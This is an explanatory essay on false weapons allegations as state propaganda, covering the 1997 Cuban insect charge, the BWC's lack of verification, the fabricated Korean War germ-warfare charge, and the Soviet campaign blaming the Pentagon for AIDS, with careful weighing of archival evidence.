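# False weapons allegations as propaganda and the loss of trust in real warnings

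## What is a weapons-hazard allegation, and when is it propaganda?

A weapons-hazard allegation is a public charge that another state is making, hiding, mishandling or using a weapon or technology that could cause mass harm. Governments traded such charges throughout the Cold War and still do. Some were true, others came from officials who knew they were false, and many remain unresolved.

A small case from the 1990s illustrates most of the difficulties. In December 1996 Cuban authorities found an infestation of *Thrips palmi*, an insect pest, and linked it to a US anti-narcotics fumigation aircraft that had flown over the island, with permission, two months earlier. Zanders (2023) reconstructs the dispute in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*. Cuba asked the United States to explain a cloud of smoke from the aircraft. Dissatisfied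 with the answer, it accused the United States of biological warfare in a note to the UN Secretary-General in April 1997. The State Department called the charge "deliberate disinformation". Member states of the treaty against biological weapons met to discuss it in August, and in December the British chairman wrote to them that it had not been possible to reach a definitive conclusion. Zanders points out that the United States could have sought independent DNA analysis to find out where the insects came from, and that Cuba could have gone on to press for a UN investigation. Neither did, so outsiders had little evidence beyond the claims of two hostile governments.

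### Disinformation, active measures and propaganda

Disinformation, the State Department's word, is false information that people spread knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true. *Diplomacy disrupted* (Sundelson, Gronvall and colleagues, 2025), a study of Russian charges at a treaty conference, defines it slightly differently, as false information that someone spreads deliberately to cause harm. Applying that definition requires establishing the accuser's purpose. Under the first definition, it is enough to establish what the accuser knew or bothered to find out, which is already hard, and purpose remains a separate question.

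"Active measures" was the Soviet term for covert political influence operations, including planting newspaper stories and forging documents. In the 1980s, for example, the KGB ran a campaign to blame the Pentagon for AIDS. The term describes a method, so an active measure could use true material as well as false.

Propaganda is the loosest of these terms. It means communication, true or false, that a government shapes for its effect on an audience.

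### Why biological work attracts suspicion

The treaty in the Cuban case was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972, the first multilateral agreement to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Article I prohibits biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. A state may therefore keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

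The same laboratory, pathogen and skill can serve public health, defence against an attack, or the attack itself, a problem known as dual use. A scientist testing a vaccine needs live organisms, equipment to grow them and staff who can handle them safely, and so would a weapons programme. Quantities, production equipment and the presence of munitions can distinguish the two, but someone has to visit the laboratory to check them. An accuser can therefore alarm listeners with a description of a legitimate laboratory that is accurate in almost every detail.

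The BWC has no inspectors and no verification system, so there is no agreed way to check a claim without trusting the accuser or the accused. Sundelson and colleagues call the convention "essentially a codified taboo" and note that members can neither formally demonstrate their own compliance nor evaluate anyone else's. Members are instead asked to exchange yearly reports on relevant activities, but they have no legal duty to do so. By Zanders's count, 99 of the 184 members submitted a report in 2022, and no collective body analyses the reports. Members who suspect a breach can also call a formal consultative meeting under Article V, as Cuba did, or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI.

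Negotiators are trying to change some of this through a working group that is due to report to the treaty's next review conference in 2027. Its seven subjects include compliance and verification. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left and had not agreed on several points, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

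Much of the material used in recent allegations comes from an American programme with peaceful aims. When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons sites were scattered across new states, and their scientists had lost pay and status and might sell what they knew. The United States began the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in 1991 to pay for securing or destroying the weapons and materials, and later also used it to try to find the scientists civilian work. The programme's biological work built on joint disease research that US navy and army medical units had been running in Africa, South America and South East Asia since as far back as the Second World War.

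Russia benefited from the programme for years, and in 1994 it helped found a science centre in Moscow with related aims. But even an accurate description of the programme can sound sinister, because the US Department of Defense pays foreign laboratories, some near Russia's borders, to work on dangerous pathogens. One of these laboratories, the Lugar Center in Georgia, has faced accusations of weapons work since it opened in 2011. Experts and diplomats from 17 countries visited in 2018 and rejected the charge. Russia was still making it at the BWC's review conference in 2022.

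### Three questions about any charge

Arguments over an allegation often confuse three questions: whether the charge is true, whether the accuser believes it, and what the accuser gains by making it. Calling a charge "disinformation" addresses the first two, because the term means a false statement made by someone who knows it is false or does not care. Calling it "propaganda" addresses only the third, so a government that dismisses a charge as propaganda has not yet said whether it is guilty.

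True charges can make good propaganda. In December 1949 a Soviet court at Khabarovsk tried twelve Japanese officers with ties to Unit 731, the centre of Japan's wartime germ-warfare programme. The crimes were real, and the United States had in fact granted the unit's leaders immunity in exchange for their data. But the Soviet government also used the trial to embarrass the United States and Japan, and claimed that the unit's former head was continuing his work on American orders. Governments can also make false charges in good faith. In the early 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of using a fungal poison, "yellow rain", in Afghanistan and South East Asia. The charge remains unproven and is probably wrong, but the officials who pressed it appear to have believed it.

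Checking whether a charge is true usually means separating the claims within it. On 12 June 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, announced new evidence of American funding for more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries, including Ukraine, in *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026). The United States had funded laboratories abroad, and had told fellow members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) about such projects for years. The claim that the laboratories did anything improper needs separate evidence. Raymond (2026), in *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, went through the declassified material and found no reference to the 120 laboratories, to US funding, or to "gain-of-function" research, the work on altered pathogens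 that the announcement was meant to help stop. The biodefence newsletter Pandora Report (2026) said the director, Tulsi Gabbard, was echoing Russian disinformation. If that is right, a senior US official was promoting a charge that a rival government had first made against the United States.

What officials believed is harder to establish, partly because a government is many people and they can change their minds. During the Korean War, China and North Korea accused the United States of spreading disease with infected insects. Leitenberg (2016), in *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons*, discusses a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea. Wu called the affair a "false alarm", which suggests an honest mistake. Leitenberg thinks that much of Wu's narrative shows active fraud, though Wu never admitted it. The two readings could both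 be right if some officials believed the first reports early in 1952 and kept making the charge after they had reason to know better. An official might also repeat a charge without ever checking it. That is not quite lying, but it is certainly not an honest mistake, which is why the definition of disinformation includes indifference to the truth.

### Who loses trust after a false charge

It is common to hear that false allegations "damage trust", which leaves open whose trust, and in what. Four different things can lose it.

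- The accuser. People who learn that a government invented one charge may give its next warning less weight because of who issued it. This is called discounting.
- The accused. Some of the audience believes the charge, or half believes it, and goes on suspecting the accused state and anyone who works with it.
- The whole class of warning. After enough false charges of germ warfare, the next one can sound like propaganda whoever makes it, including a government that has never made a false one.
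- The body that investigates. A treaty meeting or UN organ that spends its time on an invented charge, or fails to settle it, may look useless or partisan to those who would need it in a real case.

These losses don't always occur together, and one can grow as another shrinks. A lie that works does great harm to the accused and none to the accuser. Exposure shifts some of the harm to the accuser, but only among people who hear of the exposure and accept it. Soviet documents that came to light in 1998 showed that the Korean War charge was fraudulent, yet China and North Korea still maintained it when Leitenberg wrote, and an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks reports that many people in China still believe it. Among those people, the harm to the accused has lasted seventy years. An unresolved case such as Cuba's damages the procedure most, because each side can keep repeating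 what it said at the start.

Damage to the credibility of weapons warnings in general differs from the other kinds of damage because a guilty state may welcome it. A government with a secret weapons programme benefits if nobody takes such accusations seriously, and it can help cause this by making false accusations of its own, even ones that few people believe.

The evidence for the four is uneven, but for the investigating body there is at least a measurement. Sundelson and colleagues listened to every available recording of the BWC's review conference in late 2022 and timed each statement about Russia's charges against laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. The statements took up more than three hours of a meeting that members hold about once every five years, and the dispute contributed to a stunted final document. Zanders judges the result more severely, saying that the treaty received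 no formal review of its operation at all. The lost time and thin document harmed the institution, but nobody measured whether confidence in it fell. Sundelson and colleagues suggest the erosion of norms against these weapons as a possible further consequence, but do not claim to have observed it.

### What accusers stand to gain

Analysts have proposed several motives, and one campaign can serve more than one. The simplest is to damage a rival. Sundelson and colleagues describe the long series of Soviet and Russian allegations about biological weapons as an effort to sow distrust in the US government and among its allies. A government may also hope to distract from its own weapons work. The Soviet Union was running a very large biological weapons programme, in breach of the BWC, while it was blaming the Pentagon for AIDS.

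Governments at war have other motives for making these allegations. In May 2022 Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that biological work in Ukraine threatened Russia, and gave this as a justification for the invasion. War on the Rocks suggested that Russia might be making the same charges to put the United States on the defensive, and that it might also be preparing a pretext to use chemical or biological weapons itself. Allegations can also be useful at home. China's government used the alarm of 1952 to launch a mass vaccination and hygiene drive.

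The last motive is to end foreign cooperation. Zanders links the growth of Russian disinformation to the growth of Cooperative Threat Reduction in former Soviet republics, several of which were moving closer to the EU and NATO. If host governments come to see the laboratories as a political liability, the Americans may have to leave, even if no one believes the laboratories make weapons.

Inferring whether an accuser was sincere or lying is risky. The most common method, asking who benefits, is the weakest, because both kinds of accuser may benefit. The United States benefited from its charge that an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 came from an accident at a Soviet biological weapons facility, and the charge was true.

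Internal documents are far better evidence, but they tend to become available decades late, and they may reveal less than people want to know. The Soviet papers on Korea establish that the leadership in Moscow knew by the spring of 1953 that the charge was false, but they do not explain why the campaign began.

Without documents, an observer can ask whether the accuser behaved like a government that wanted an answer. Cuba asked the United States about the insects within days of finding them, and asked the UN's food and agriculture agency for technical help against them. Russia, as far as Zanders can establish, held several months of press conferences and Security Council meetings in 2022 before it asked the United States any questions, and kept adding new allegations, so that the accused could never finish replying. An observer can also ask what the accuser was in a position to know. Sundelson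 and colleagues argue that Russia, having taken the programme's money for years, knew well that it was peaceful.

None of this is proof, because a cynical government can follow every procedure for show, and a sincere one may refuse an inquiry if it thinks the investigators are biased. What one ministry knew also does not establish what a president or a general believed. An accuser's conduct can still be strong evidence that it did not care about the truth, even if what it hoped to gain remains unclear. Zanders, who has attended BWC meetings since 1996 and treats the Russian charges as manifestly false, still calls the precise motives for the campaign against the American programme "uncertain".

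## How was the germ-warfare charge of the Korean War constructed?

Researchers can trace how officials constructed the charge because internal papers from two of the accusing governments are now available. Weathersby's *Deceiving the Deceivers* translates and assesses the Soviet documents that surfaced in 1998. Leitenberg's *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* compares them with the scientific and diplomatic record. Both conclude that the accusers faked evidence, though some writers still hold that the attacks took place.

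### Why people could believe it

Japan really had waged germ warfare in China during the Second World War, in one case by dropping disease-carrying fleas on the city of Changde. The American immunity deal with Unit 731 and its commander, Shiro Ishii, probably made the later charge more credible. At the time of the Khabarovsk trial, General MacArthur's command in Tokyo twice denied knowing of any Japanese germ warfare in China. Those denials were false, as Leitenberg notes in an essay printed alongside Weathersby's.

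The United States also had a biological weapons programme, and it did not ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of such weapons, until 1975. Soviet advisers had warned Chinese officers that the Americans might use them in Korea. Chinese and North Korean troops were suffering from typhus, cholera and dysentery, and many of the Chinese had come through Manchuria, where plague was endemic. With American aircraft constantly overhead, a commander who found strange insects near his trenches had some reason to be suspicious.

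### From smallpox to infected insects

The accusers made the charge twice. The first attempt began early in 1951, when the Chinese press reported that Ishii was working for the Americans and that MacArthur was mass-producing germs. On 8 May North Korea's foreign minister cabled the president of the UN Security Council that American forces had spread smallpox the previous winter. A Soviet medical adviser named Selivanov later wrote that he had helped Korean doctors write a statement on the subject. China also alleged poison gas attacks. Washington apparently made no official reply, and by the end of July the charges had stopped.

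The second attempt began with reports in late January 1952 of insects on the snow at the front. On 18 February China's acting chief of staff told Mao Zedong that laboratory results were two days away but specialists suspected cholera, typhoid and plague. The foreign minister, Zhou Enlai, drew up a plan that included speeding up the tests and denouncing the United States to the world. On 21 February Mao telegraphed Stalin that initial analysis had found cholera and plague. But Wu Zhili, the Chinese health chief whose laboratory had cultured the first specimens, wrote in his memoir that the laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria.

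North Korea published the charge on 22 February. According to the Soviet ambassador, it was hurrying to get ahead of China. Zhou endorsed the charge two days later. On 8 March he claimed that 448 American aircraft had dropped germ-carrying insects on north-east China in less than a week.

The list of alleged weapons grew to include eighteen species of insects and spiders, along with voles and clams. They supposedly carried plague, cholera, anthrax and other diseases, and fell in paper packets, pottery and leaflet bombs. Many of the methods matched those Japanese officers had described at their trial. Western scientists objected that insects dropped on snow would freeze and that some of the bacteria in the published photographs were harmless. China eventually counted 955 sorties over its north-east in about a month, but neither accuser claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germs.

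### Confessions and friendly investigators

In May 1952 Radio Peking and *Pravda* carried excerpts from the confessions of two captured American airmen. Leitenberg counts about 25 such confessions, while *Lessons from the First Time Russia Accused the United States of Biowarfare* (Crane 2022) puts the number as high as 38. The confessions mixed technical detail about bombs and insects with phrases like "warmongers of Wall Street", and few outside observers thought the airmen had written them. The airmen retracted their confessions after their release in 1953, and those who gave statements that September described torture and death threats.

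The retractions alone are not conclusive, since the men made them to their own military. But captured ground troops had also "admitted" firing germ-filled artillery shells, a weapon the United States did not have, so their captors could evidently extract false confessions.

The accusers also invited investigators of their own choosing. A team of lawyers came in March 1952, and the International Scientific Commission, which the Soviet-controlled World Peace Council convened, followed in the summer. Its chairman was Joseph Needham, an eminent British biochemist and Marxist who had helped investigate Japanese germ warfare during the Second World War. Its only bacteriologist was Nikolai Zhukov-Verezhnikov, who had been the chief medical expert at the Soviet trial and also worked for Soviet state security.

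The commission produced a 669-page report that blamed the United States for about fifty incidents. Its members interviewed witnesses and prisoners but did no field investigation or laboratory analysis of their own. When a reporter asked Needham what proof he had that a plague sample had come from a swarm of voles, as the Chinese said, he replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists."

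An account by Tibor Méray, a Hungarian war correspondent, in the appendix to *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* helps explain how honest visitors came to believe the charge. In March 1952 officials took him to a frozen river, where he saw live flies crawling on the ice, and told him that a laboratory had found cholera in them. He believed it and wrote about it. Five years later, in Paris, he described what he had seen to leading French scientists. They asked whether he had watched a plane drop the flies or been in the laboratory when anyone found the cholera, and he had done neither.

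### Keeping neutral investigators out

On 4 March 1952 the US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, asked the accusers to admit the International Committee of the Red Cross. The Red Cross proposed a team of Swiss, Indian and Pakistani members and wrote repeatedly to China and North Korea. Neither government answered directly, and the Red Cross gave up at the end of April. Chinese broadcasts called it a lackey of American imperialism, although China had asked it to investigate Japanese germ warfare in the previous war. China and North Korea also refused help from the World Health Organization, which China said would only gather intelligence on how well the weapons worked.

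Soviet foreign ministry files, which are open to researchers, show how Moscow helped. Weathersby found that in March 1952, before North Korea had requested any advice, the deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked his staff what rules the Geneva Conventions set for investigations. They advised him that North Korea could lawfully refuse a Red Cross investigation. In April the foreign minister asked Stalin to approve a reply rejecting the World Health Organization's offer on the ground that the organization lacked proper international authority.

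A government might want to keep foreigners out of a war zone even if its charge were true. But these files undermine Moscow's later claim that its allies had misled it, and their value does not depend on the disputed documents published in 1998.

### The Soviet documents of 1998

In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published extracts from twelve documents said to come from the Russian Presidential Archive. The archive did not let researchers photocopy documents, so someone had copied the texts by hand and typed them up. One is a fragment of a telegram Mao sent to Stalin on 21 February 1952. The other eleven date from April to June 1953, just after Stalin's death.

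Soviet officials who had served in North Korea described how evidence was faked. Glukhov, a former security adviser, wrote that the North Koreans, with Soviet help, prepared two "false areas of exposure" for the visiting scientists and obtained cholera bacteria from corpses. Soviet advisers then set off explosions near the visitors to make them leave. The Soviet ambassador, Vladimir Razuvaev, described false plague regions and staged burials, and reported a proposal to infect prisoners awaiting execution. According to a memorandum by Lavrenti Beria, who controlled the security services, two condemned Koreans were infected.

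Beria collected these statements during the struggle to succeed Stalin and used them to accuse Semyon Ignatiev, a rival's protégé, of hiding the fraud from the leadership. The new leaders also wanted to end the war and feared embarrassment if the fabrication came out. On 7 April 1953, before the advisers wrote their statements, the Soviet delegation at the UN offered to withdraw the charge if the United States dropped its call for an inquiry.

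On 2 May the Soviet government approved a message telling Mao that it had been "misled" and that the accusations were "fictitious". It recommended that China and North Korea stop publishing them. Mao blamed reports from his commanders in the field. Pak Chang-ok, a senior North Korean official, expressed surprise: "We were convinced that everything was known in Moscow."

The campaign subsided, but Mao had not given it up. In November 1953 he wrote to Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, that he planned to publish statements by nineteen American prisoners because the United States was accusing China at the UN of extracting the statements by torture.

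#### Are the documents genuine?

The typed copies have no seals, signatures or archive references, and nobody knows how the copyist chose them. Weathersby accepted them because the names, dates and events fitted other records and because such an intricate set would have been very hard to forge. Later discoveries have strengthened her case. In 2010 a Russian archive published Mao's telegram in full, and it matches the 1998 fragment down to the number of alleged attacks and the names of three Japanese officers. Two Soviet agenda records that Leitenberg published in 2016 show that the party leadership discussed the advisers' report on 24 April 1953, and one of them lists memoranda by Beria and Foreign Minister Molotov with the same dates as the typed copies. Leitenberg adds that three former Soviet officials privately confirmed the documents, but he dates this to 1990, which is probably a misprint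 because the documents surfaced eight years later.

None of this proves that the advisers told the truth. Soviet security services routinely produced false testimony, and this testimony was useful to Beria. Weathersby answers that the whole leadership acted on the testimony by sending Mao a message that was bound to insult an important ally. This is a good argument, but a witness from outside the Soviet system would strengthen it.

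### What Wu Zhili adds

Wu dated his memoir September 1997, a few months before the Soviet documents appeared, and a Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death. He wrote that the fleas on the snow were mostly snow fleas, a harmless insect that appears naturally in winter. His staff investigated many reports and in 1952 found no patient or death that they could connect with germ warfare. When he told the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, that he could find no evidence, Peng accused him of speaking for the enemy, and Wu expected to be beheaded.

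Wu kept his post and helped to supply the evidence. An assistant spent five days fetching two tubes of plague bacteria from Shenyang, and Wu gave one to a North Korean health official. One lieutenant had found fleas in a thatched hut, where fleas are common. He did not want to tell the commission that he had found them in the open, but Wu's people persuaded him to. Wu was so worried about the lack of proof that he suggested a colleague inject him with plague, so that Wu's own death could serve as evidence.

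The memoir is less clear about when China's leaders knew. Wu recalled a telegram from the party's Central Committee saying that the enemy had not used germ weapons, but that the scare could still be used to improve health work. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* dates the telegram to within days of the first reports, which would mean the leaders knew the charge was false before they made it. But Wu gives no date, and he says the telegram also criticised him for lack of vigilance, which is odd if the Committee knew there had been no attack. Weathersby thinks the first reports were sincere and Mao carried on after learning they were wrong. Leitenberg suspects the charge was planned from the start. Neither can settle the question without the Chinese archives.

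### The case that the attacks happened

The fullest recent defence of the charge is *Biological Warfare in Korea*, by a son of John W. Powell, an American editor in Shanghai who printed the allegations during the war. The book relies heavily on the commission's report. Critics had pointed out that nobody saw aircraft release insects at night; people found insects the next morning and inferred that aircraft had dropped them. He replies that so many cases cannot be coincidence. But American aircraft flew over North Korea constantly, and the authorities had sent soldiers and civilians out to search for insects, so people would have found them after flights whether or not the aircraft had dropped any.

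He also argues that the United States had the means. He writes that it had made thousands of small anthrax bombs in 1944 and that spending on germ weapons rose sharply from 1950. Leitenberg replies that between 1945 and the end of the Korean War the only biological weapon the country produced was a wheat disease, which nobody accused it of using. Its first weapon against people, which spread brucellosis, was ready in late 1954. This does not rule out a small secret experiment, but Powell spent years obtaining thousands of pages of American records and, as his son acknowledges, never found documents proving that an attack took place.

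The only physical test of the charge came in 2002, when American and Chinese scientists analysed about 200 anthrax samples from Chinese collections, including some attributed to the alleged American attacks. All were strains native to China.

In Truthout's *Suppressing US War Crimes* (2018), the same writer calls the newer evidence, both the Soviet documents and Wu's memoir, forged. His doubts about the typed copies were reasonable in 1998, but the article does not address the telegram published in 2010 or the agenda records. Against the memoir, he argues that another text by Wu tells the story differently and in another style, and that the Chinese for "false alarm" is closer to "needless panic". The difference between the texts deserves an explanation, but the translation matters little because the memoir also quotes a former chief of staff as saying outright that the Americans had not used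 germ weapons.

### How Washington answered, and who believed it

Besides denying the charge, American diplomats tried to make the accusers' refusal of an inquiry as visible as possible. Crane describes a plan by John Hickerson, the State Department official responsible for UN affairs. In the summer of 1952, the United States proposed a Red Cross investigation in the Security Council, expecting the Soviet Union to veto it. After the veto, it proposed a second resolution, under which the Council would presume the charges false because the accusers had blocked the investigation. The Soviet Union vetoed that too. In April 1953, the General Assembly voted 51 to 5 for a commission of inquiry, which China and North Korea refused to assist. That autumn, American delegates presented the airmen's retractions.

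Leitenberg thinks Washington missed its best opportunities to rebut the charge. It never organised a scientific rebuttal, although eminent biologists could have tested many of the claims without visiting North Korea. It kept secret its policy of using germ weapons only in retaliation, even while Soviet delegates were stressing that the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. One American ambassador called the protocol obsolete. The government also charged Powell with sedition, in a case that ended in a mistrial in 1959.

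Crane judges the response more favourably, concluding that it discredited the charge in most of the world outside the communist countries. He bases this on UN votes and press coverage, not on surveys of opinion. But the charge had some effect in India and Pakistan, where it fitted existing suspicions about how Americans treated Asians. Pakistan abstained on the second resolution. Crowds also protested in Western European capitals, and 10,000 people in Toronto came to hear a Canadian missionary who had toured the alleged attack sites.

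American officials worried that the charge might be cover for a communist germ attack, and this fear helped expand the real American weapons programme. But the charge had its greatest effect in China and North Korea. Chinese soldiers sometimes panicked during ordinary spring epidemics because they mistook them for American attacks. North Korean civilians became so angry that they hunted for downed airmen, who then had almost no chance of escaping capture.

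## How did the Soviet Union spread the story that the United States made AIDS?

In Korea the accusers had to stage the evidence of an attack, but thirty years later the KGB, the Soviet security service, could exploit a real epidemic. American doctors described AIDS in 1981, and two research teams announced the virus behind it in May 1983. Scientists still did not know where the virus came from when the KGB began to claim that the Pentagon had made it at Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland.

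The KGB picked up theories that were already circulating in the United States and added the name of a laboratory, the historian Douglas Selvage argues in the MIT Press Reader interview *Lessons From Operation “Denver”* (2020). He points out that some gay Americans were accusing their government of making the virus in 1983, partly out of anger at the Reagan administration's slow response. Similar theories spread among black Americans, who had good reason for distrust. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service had watched syphilis progress in black sharecroppers without giving them effective treatment.

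### The letter in *Patriot*

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi that the KGB reputedly set up, printed a letter from New York under the headline "AIDS may invade India". The paper described the anonymous writer only as "a well-known American scientist and anthropologist". *Disinformation squared* (Geissler and Sprinkle, 2013) reprints the main passage. According to the letter, the Pentagon had hired scientists from the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the US public health agency, to look for unfamiliar viruses in Africa and Latin America, and experts at Fort Detrick had developed a new weapon from these and might have tested it on Haitians, drug users and gay men. The next experiments would take place in Pakistan, and the disease would spread from there to India.

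Much of the background was true. Fort Detrick had been the centre of the American germ-weapons programme until President Nixon ended it in 1969, and the CDC did study dangerous viruses in a high-security laboratory. The historian Thomas Rid put the mixture at about 20 per cent forgery and 80 per cent fact, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver*. His figure is an impression, but it helps explain why the letter was hard to dismiss, because a reader who checked three or four statements might well have found them correct. The Pakistani detail also had a precedent. In 1982 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had accused a University of Maryland research station in Lahore of breeding mosquitoes to spread disease, and the uproar forced the station's director to leave the country.

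The letter's date and origin are uncertain. Many accounts date it 17 July, but the copy that Geissler and Sprinkle obtained through the State Department has "July 16, 83" handwritten on it. When an Indian reporter asked *Patriot* for a copy in 1986, the editor offered to look but never produced one, and a British newspaper reported that no such letter had appeared. Nobody has found a KGB order to plant the letter, but Geissler and Sprinkle presume that the KGB was behind it, and *Patriot*'s Soviet ties and Moscow's later use of the letter support that view.

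### A second attempt in 1985

At first the letter drew little attention. A State Department list of published versions of the story has one entry from 1983 and the next from 1985. By then the KGB had decided to try again. On 7 September 1985 it telegraphed Bulgarian state security that it was conducting active measures on AIDS. It wrote that the goal was "to create a favorable opinion for us abroad" that the disease came from "secret experiments with a new type of biological weapon" that had spun out of control. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in the Bulgarian archives, and he and Selvage published a translation in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”* (2019). It is the earliest document found so far that shows the KGB running the campaign.

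The KGB told the Bulgarian service that a Pentagon experiment was "the most likely assumption" about the origin of AIDS. As evidence it cited "facts" from the press of developing countries, "in particular India". These were the claims in *Patriot*, a text the KGB had probably planted itself and was now presenting to an ally as independent support. The KGB had decided what it wanted people to believe and then gathered material to support it, which fits the definition of disinformation whatever individual officers believed about the virus.

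*Literaturnaya Gazeta* published the story on 30 October 1985, in an article by Valentin Zapevalov called "Panic in the West". Zapevalov cited *Patriot* as though it were an ordinary newspaper from a non-aligned country. A friendly foreign newspaper was useful because people who would have distrusted a charge from Moscow could now read one that seemed to come from India, and originally from an American.

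Soviet media also cited John Seale, a British specialist in venereal disease with no known connection to the KGB. In August 1985 Seale had written that the virus probably came from a green monkey. By his own account, the Soviet articles then led him to consider seriously that someone had made it. On 26 December Radio Moscow told its English-speaking listeners that Seale had concluded the virus was artificial, and presented this as support for the story about American weapons. Seale did not accept that the virus was an American weapon. The next day the West German tabloid *Bild* reported his claim that Soviet weapons scientists had bred it. Soviet journalists had influenced Seale, then quoted him as confirmation and left out the parts of his view that did not suit them.

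Selvage describes the same circle in the United States, where the KGB cited American conspiracy theorists who in turn cited texts linked to the KGB. The circle even included the organisation of Lyndon LaRouche, a far-right perennial presidential candidate, which claimed that Soviet infiltrators had made the virus at Fort Detrick. LaRouche's people and the Soviet press attacked each other while borrowing from each other's theories.

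### Jakob Segal's theory

Seale was an awkward ally because he kept suggesting that the virus might be Soviet. Jakob Segal, a retired biology professor in East Berlin, suited Moscow much better. He was a Soviet citizen and a convinced communist. He worked on the subject with his wife Lilli, a survivor of Auschwitz who was studying the crimes of Nazi doctors.

From late 1985 Segal argued that scientists had spliced together a sheep virus, visna, and a human leukaemia virus, HTLV-1, in a new high-security laboratory at Fort Detrick in 1977. He said they then tested the new virus on long-term prisoners who volunteered in return for their freedom. In his account, the prisoners seemed healthy because AIDS takes years to appear, so they were released and carried the virus to New York.

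Segal also drew on real facts. Fort Detrick had opened such a laboratory in 1977, for cancer research, and Segal had read about it in an East German popular science book. In 1969 a Pentagon official, Donald MacArthur, had told Congress that within five to ten years scientists could make an artificial agent to which nobody had natural immunity. The Segals later called his testimony "documentary proof", although MacArthur had also said the Defense Department was not doing such research.

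Specialists could see the errors in Segal's theory at the time. He insisted that a virus made of parts from two others could not arise in nature, but biologists had known since 1946 that viruses recombine. Stored samples, including one from Kinshasa in 1959, also showed that people had carried HIV before anyone could splice genes. (Researchers have since traced the main form of HIV to a chimpanzee virus that passed to a human in about 1908.) Segal sent his theory to Benno Müller-Hill, a prominent West German geneticist, who replied that it was unproven and that it would be irresponsible to present it to the public as fact.

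Soviet scientists also knew better, and their government could have asked them where AIDS came from. Viktor Zhdanov, who directed a leading virology institute in Moscow, told a Soviet newspaper in 1985 that the disease seemed to come from African monkeys.

### Harare and the world's press

In late August 1986, leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside both Cold War blocs, met in Harare, Zimbabwe. Someone gave journalists and delegates a brochure containing the Segals' study, under the title "AIDS: USA home-made evil, NOT out of AFRICA".

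The study's title helps explain its success. Western scientists were saying, correctly, that the virus had come from Africa, but the evidence was still thin and many Africans heard the claim as an accusation. Segal's theory moved the blame to the United States. A Zimbabwean magazine reviewed the study warmly, and a Ugandan weekly reprinted the review. Newspapers in Ghana and Tanzania ran the allegations repeatedly, and the State Department said Soviet news agency staff helped them do so.

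Publications now began to repeat one another's reports. The Moscow magazine *New Times* carried the theory in September and called the Segals "French scientists". The *Morning Star*, a communist newspaper in London, then quoted it. On 26 October the *Sunday Express* became the first major Western paper to run the story, and Lilli Segal wrote of an "endless queue of journalists" over the next fortnight. On 31 October *Pravda* printed a cartoon of an American officer paying a scientist for a test tube full of tiny swastikas. The caption attributed the charge to "some Western experts". By this time an editor could take the story from an Indian daily, a British tabloid or an African magazine and credit it to a professor, without using a Soviet source.

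Americans heard the accusation on 30 March 1987, when Dan Rather reported it on the *CBS Evening News* without a reply from the US government. The State Department's list of stories carrying the claim, as Geissler and Sprinkle summarise it, grew from 13 in 1985 to 49 in 1986 and 92 in the first seven months of 1987. The US government compiled that list while it was fighting the campaign, and the number of stories does not show how many readers believed them. The KGB was pleased, and in 1987 it told the Bulgarians that Segal's writings had "gained considerable resonance in African countries".

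### How much did the Stasi do?

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry of State Security, joined the campaign under the codename "Denver". Popular accounts usually call the campaign "Operation Infektion", a name that comes from Günter Bohnsack, a former Stasi officer whose office was not directly involved. Selvage and Nehring did not find that name in the East German or Bulgarian files on AIDS. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch registered "Denver" on 17 July 1986, and nobody knows why it chose that name. Its officers later used "Denver" and "Detrick" interchangeably, which suggests that the name confused them.

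Historians disagree about what the Stasi did under that name, and above all about whether it steered Segal. Boghardt (2009), in *Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, gave the Stasi a leading part, drawing on Bohnsack and a former East German diplomat. In his account, the KGB told the East Germans to take a "scientific approach", and a colleague briefed by the Stasi probably passed the idea to Segal without saying where it came from. He also described four Stasi and twenty KGB officers handing out the brochure in Harare.

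Geissler and Sprinkle reject nearly all of this. They went through Segal's private papers and found that he had posted his manuscripts abroad himself, lobbied experts who disagreed with him, and kept defending the theory after East Germany and the Soviet Union no longer existed. The Stasi had trouble keeping track of what he was doing. In October 1986 one of its colonels was still guessing how a copy of the study had reached California. East German diplomats and journalists who had attended the Harare summit remembered no brochure and said that the two Stasi officers Bohnsack had named were not there. The ruling party also refused to let East Germany's official media print the theory. Kurt Hager, the Politburo member responsible for science, noted that Segal himself called it a hypothesis and should take responsibility for it.

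Geissler was a biologist in East Germany and argued against Segal's theory there in the 1980s, so he knows the dispute first-hand but is not neutral. Still, he and Sprinkle are right to distrust Bohnsack. In a 1992 book, Bohnsack and a fellow officer boasted that the bestselling novelist Johannes Mario Simmel had unwittingly adopted the details of their story. But a scientist in Simmel's novel says there are no indications that the virus escaped from a laboratory.

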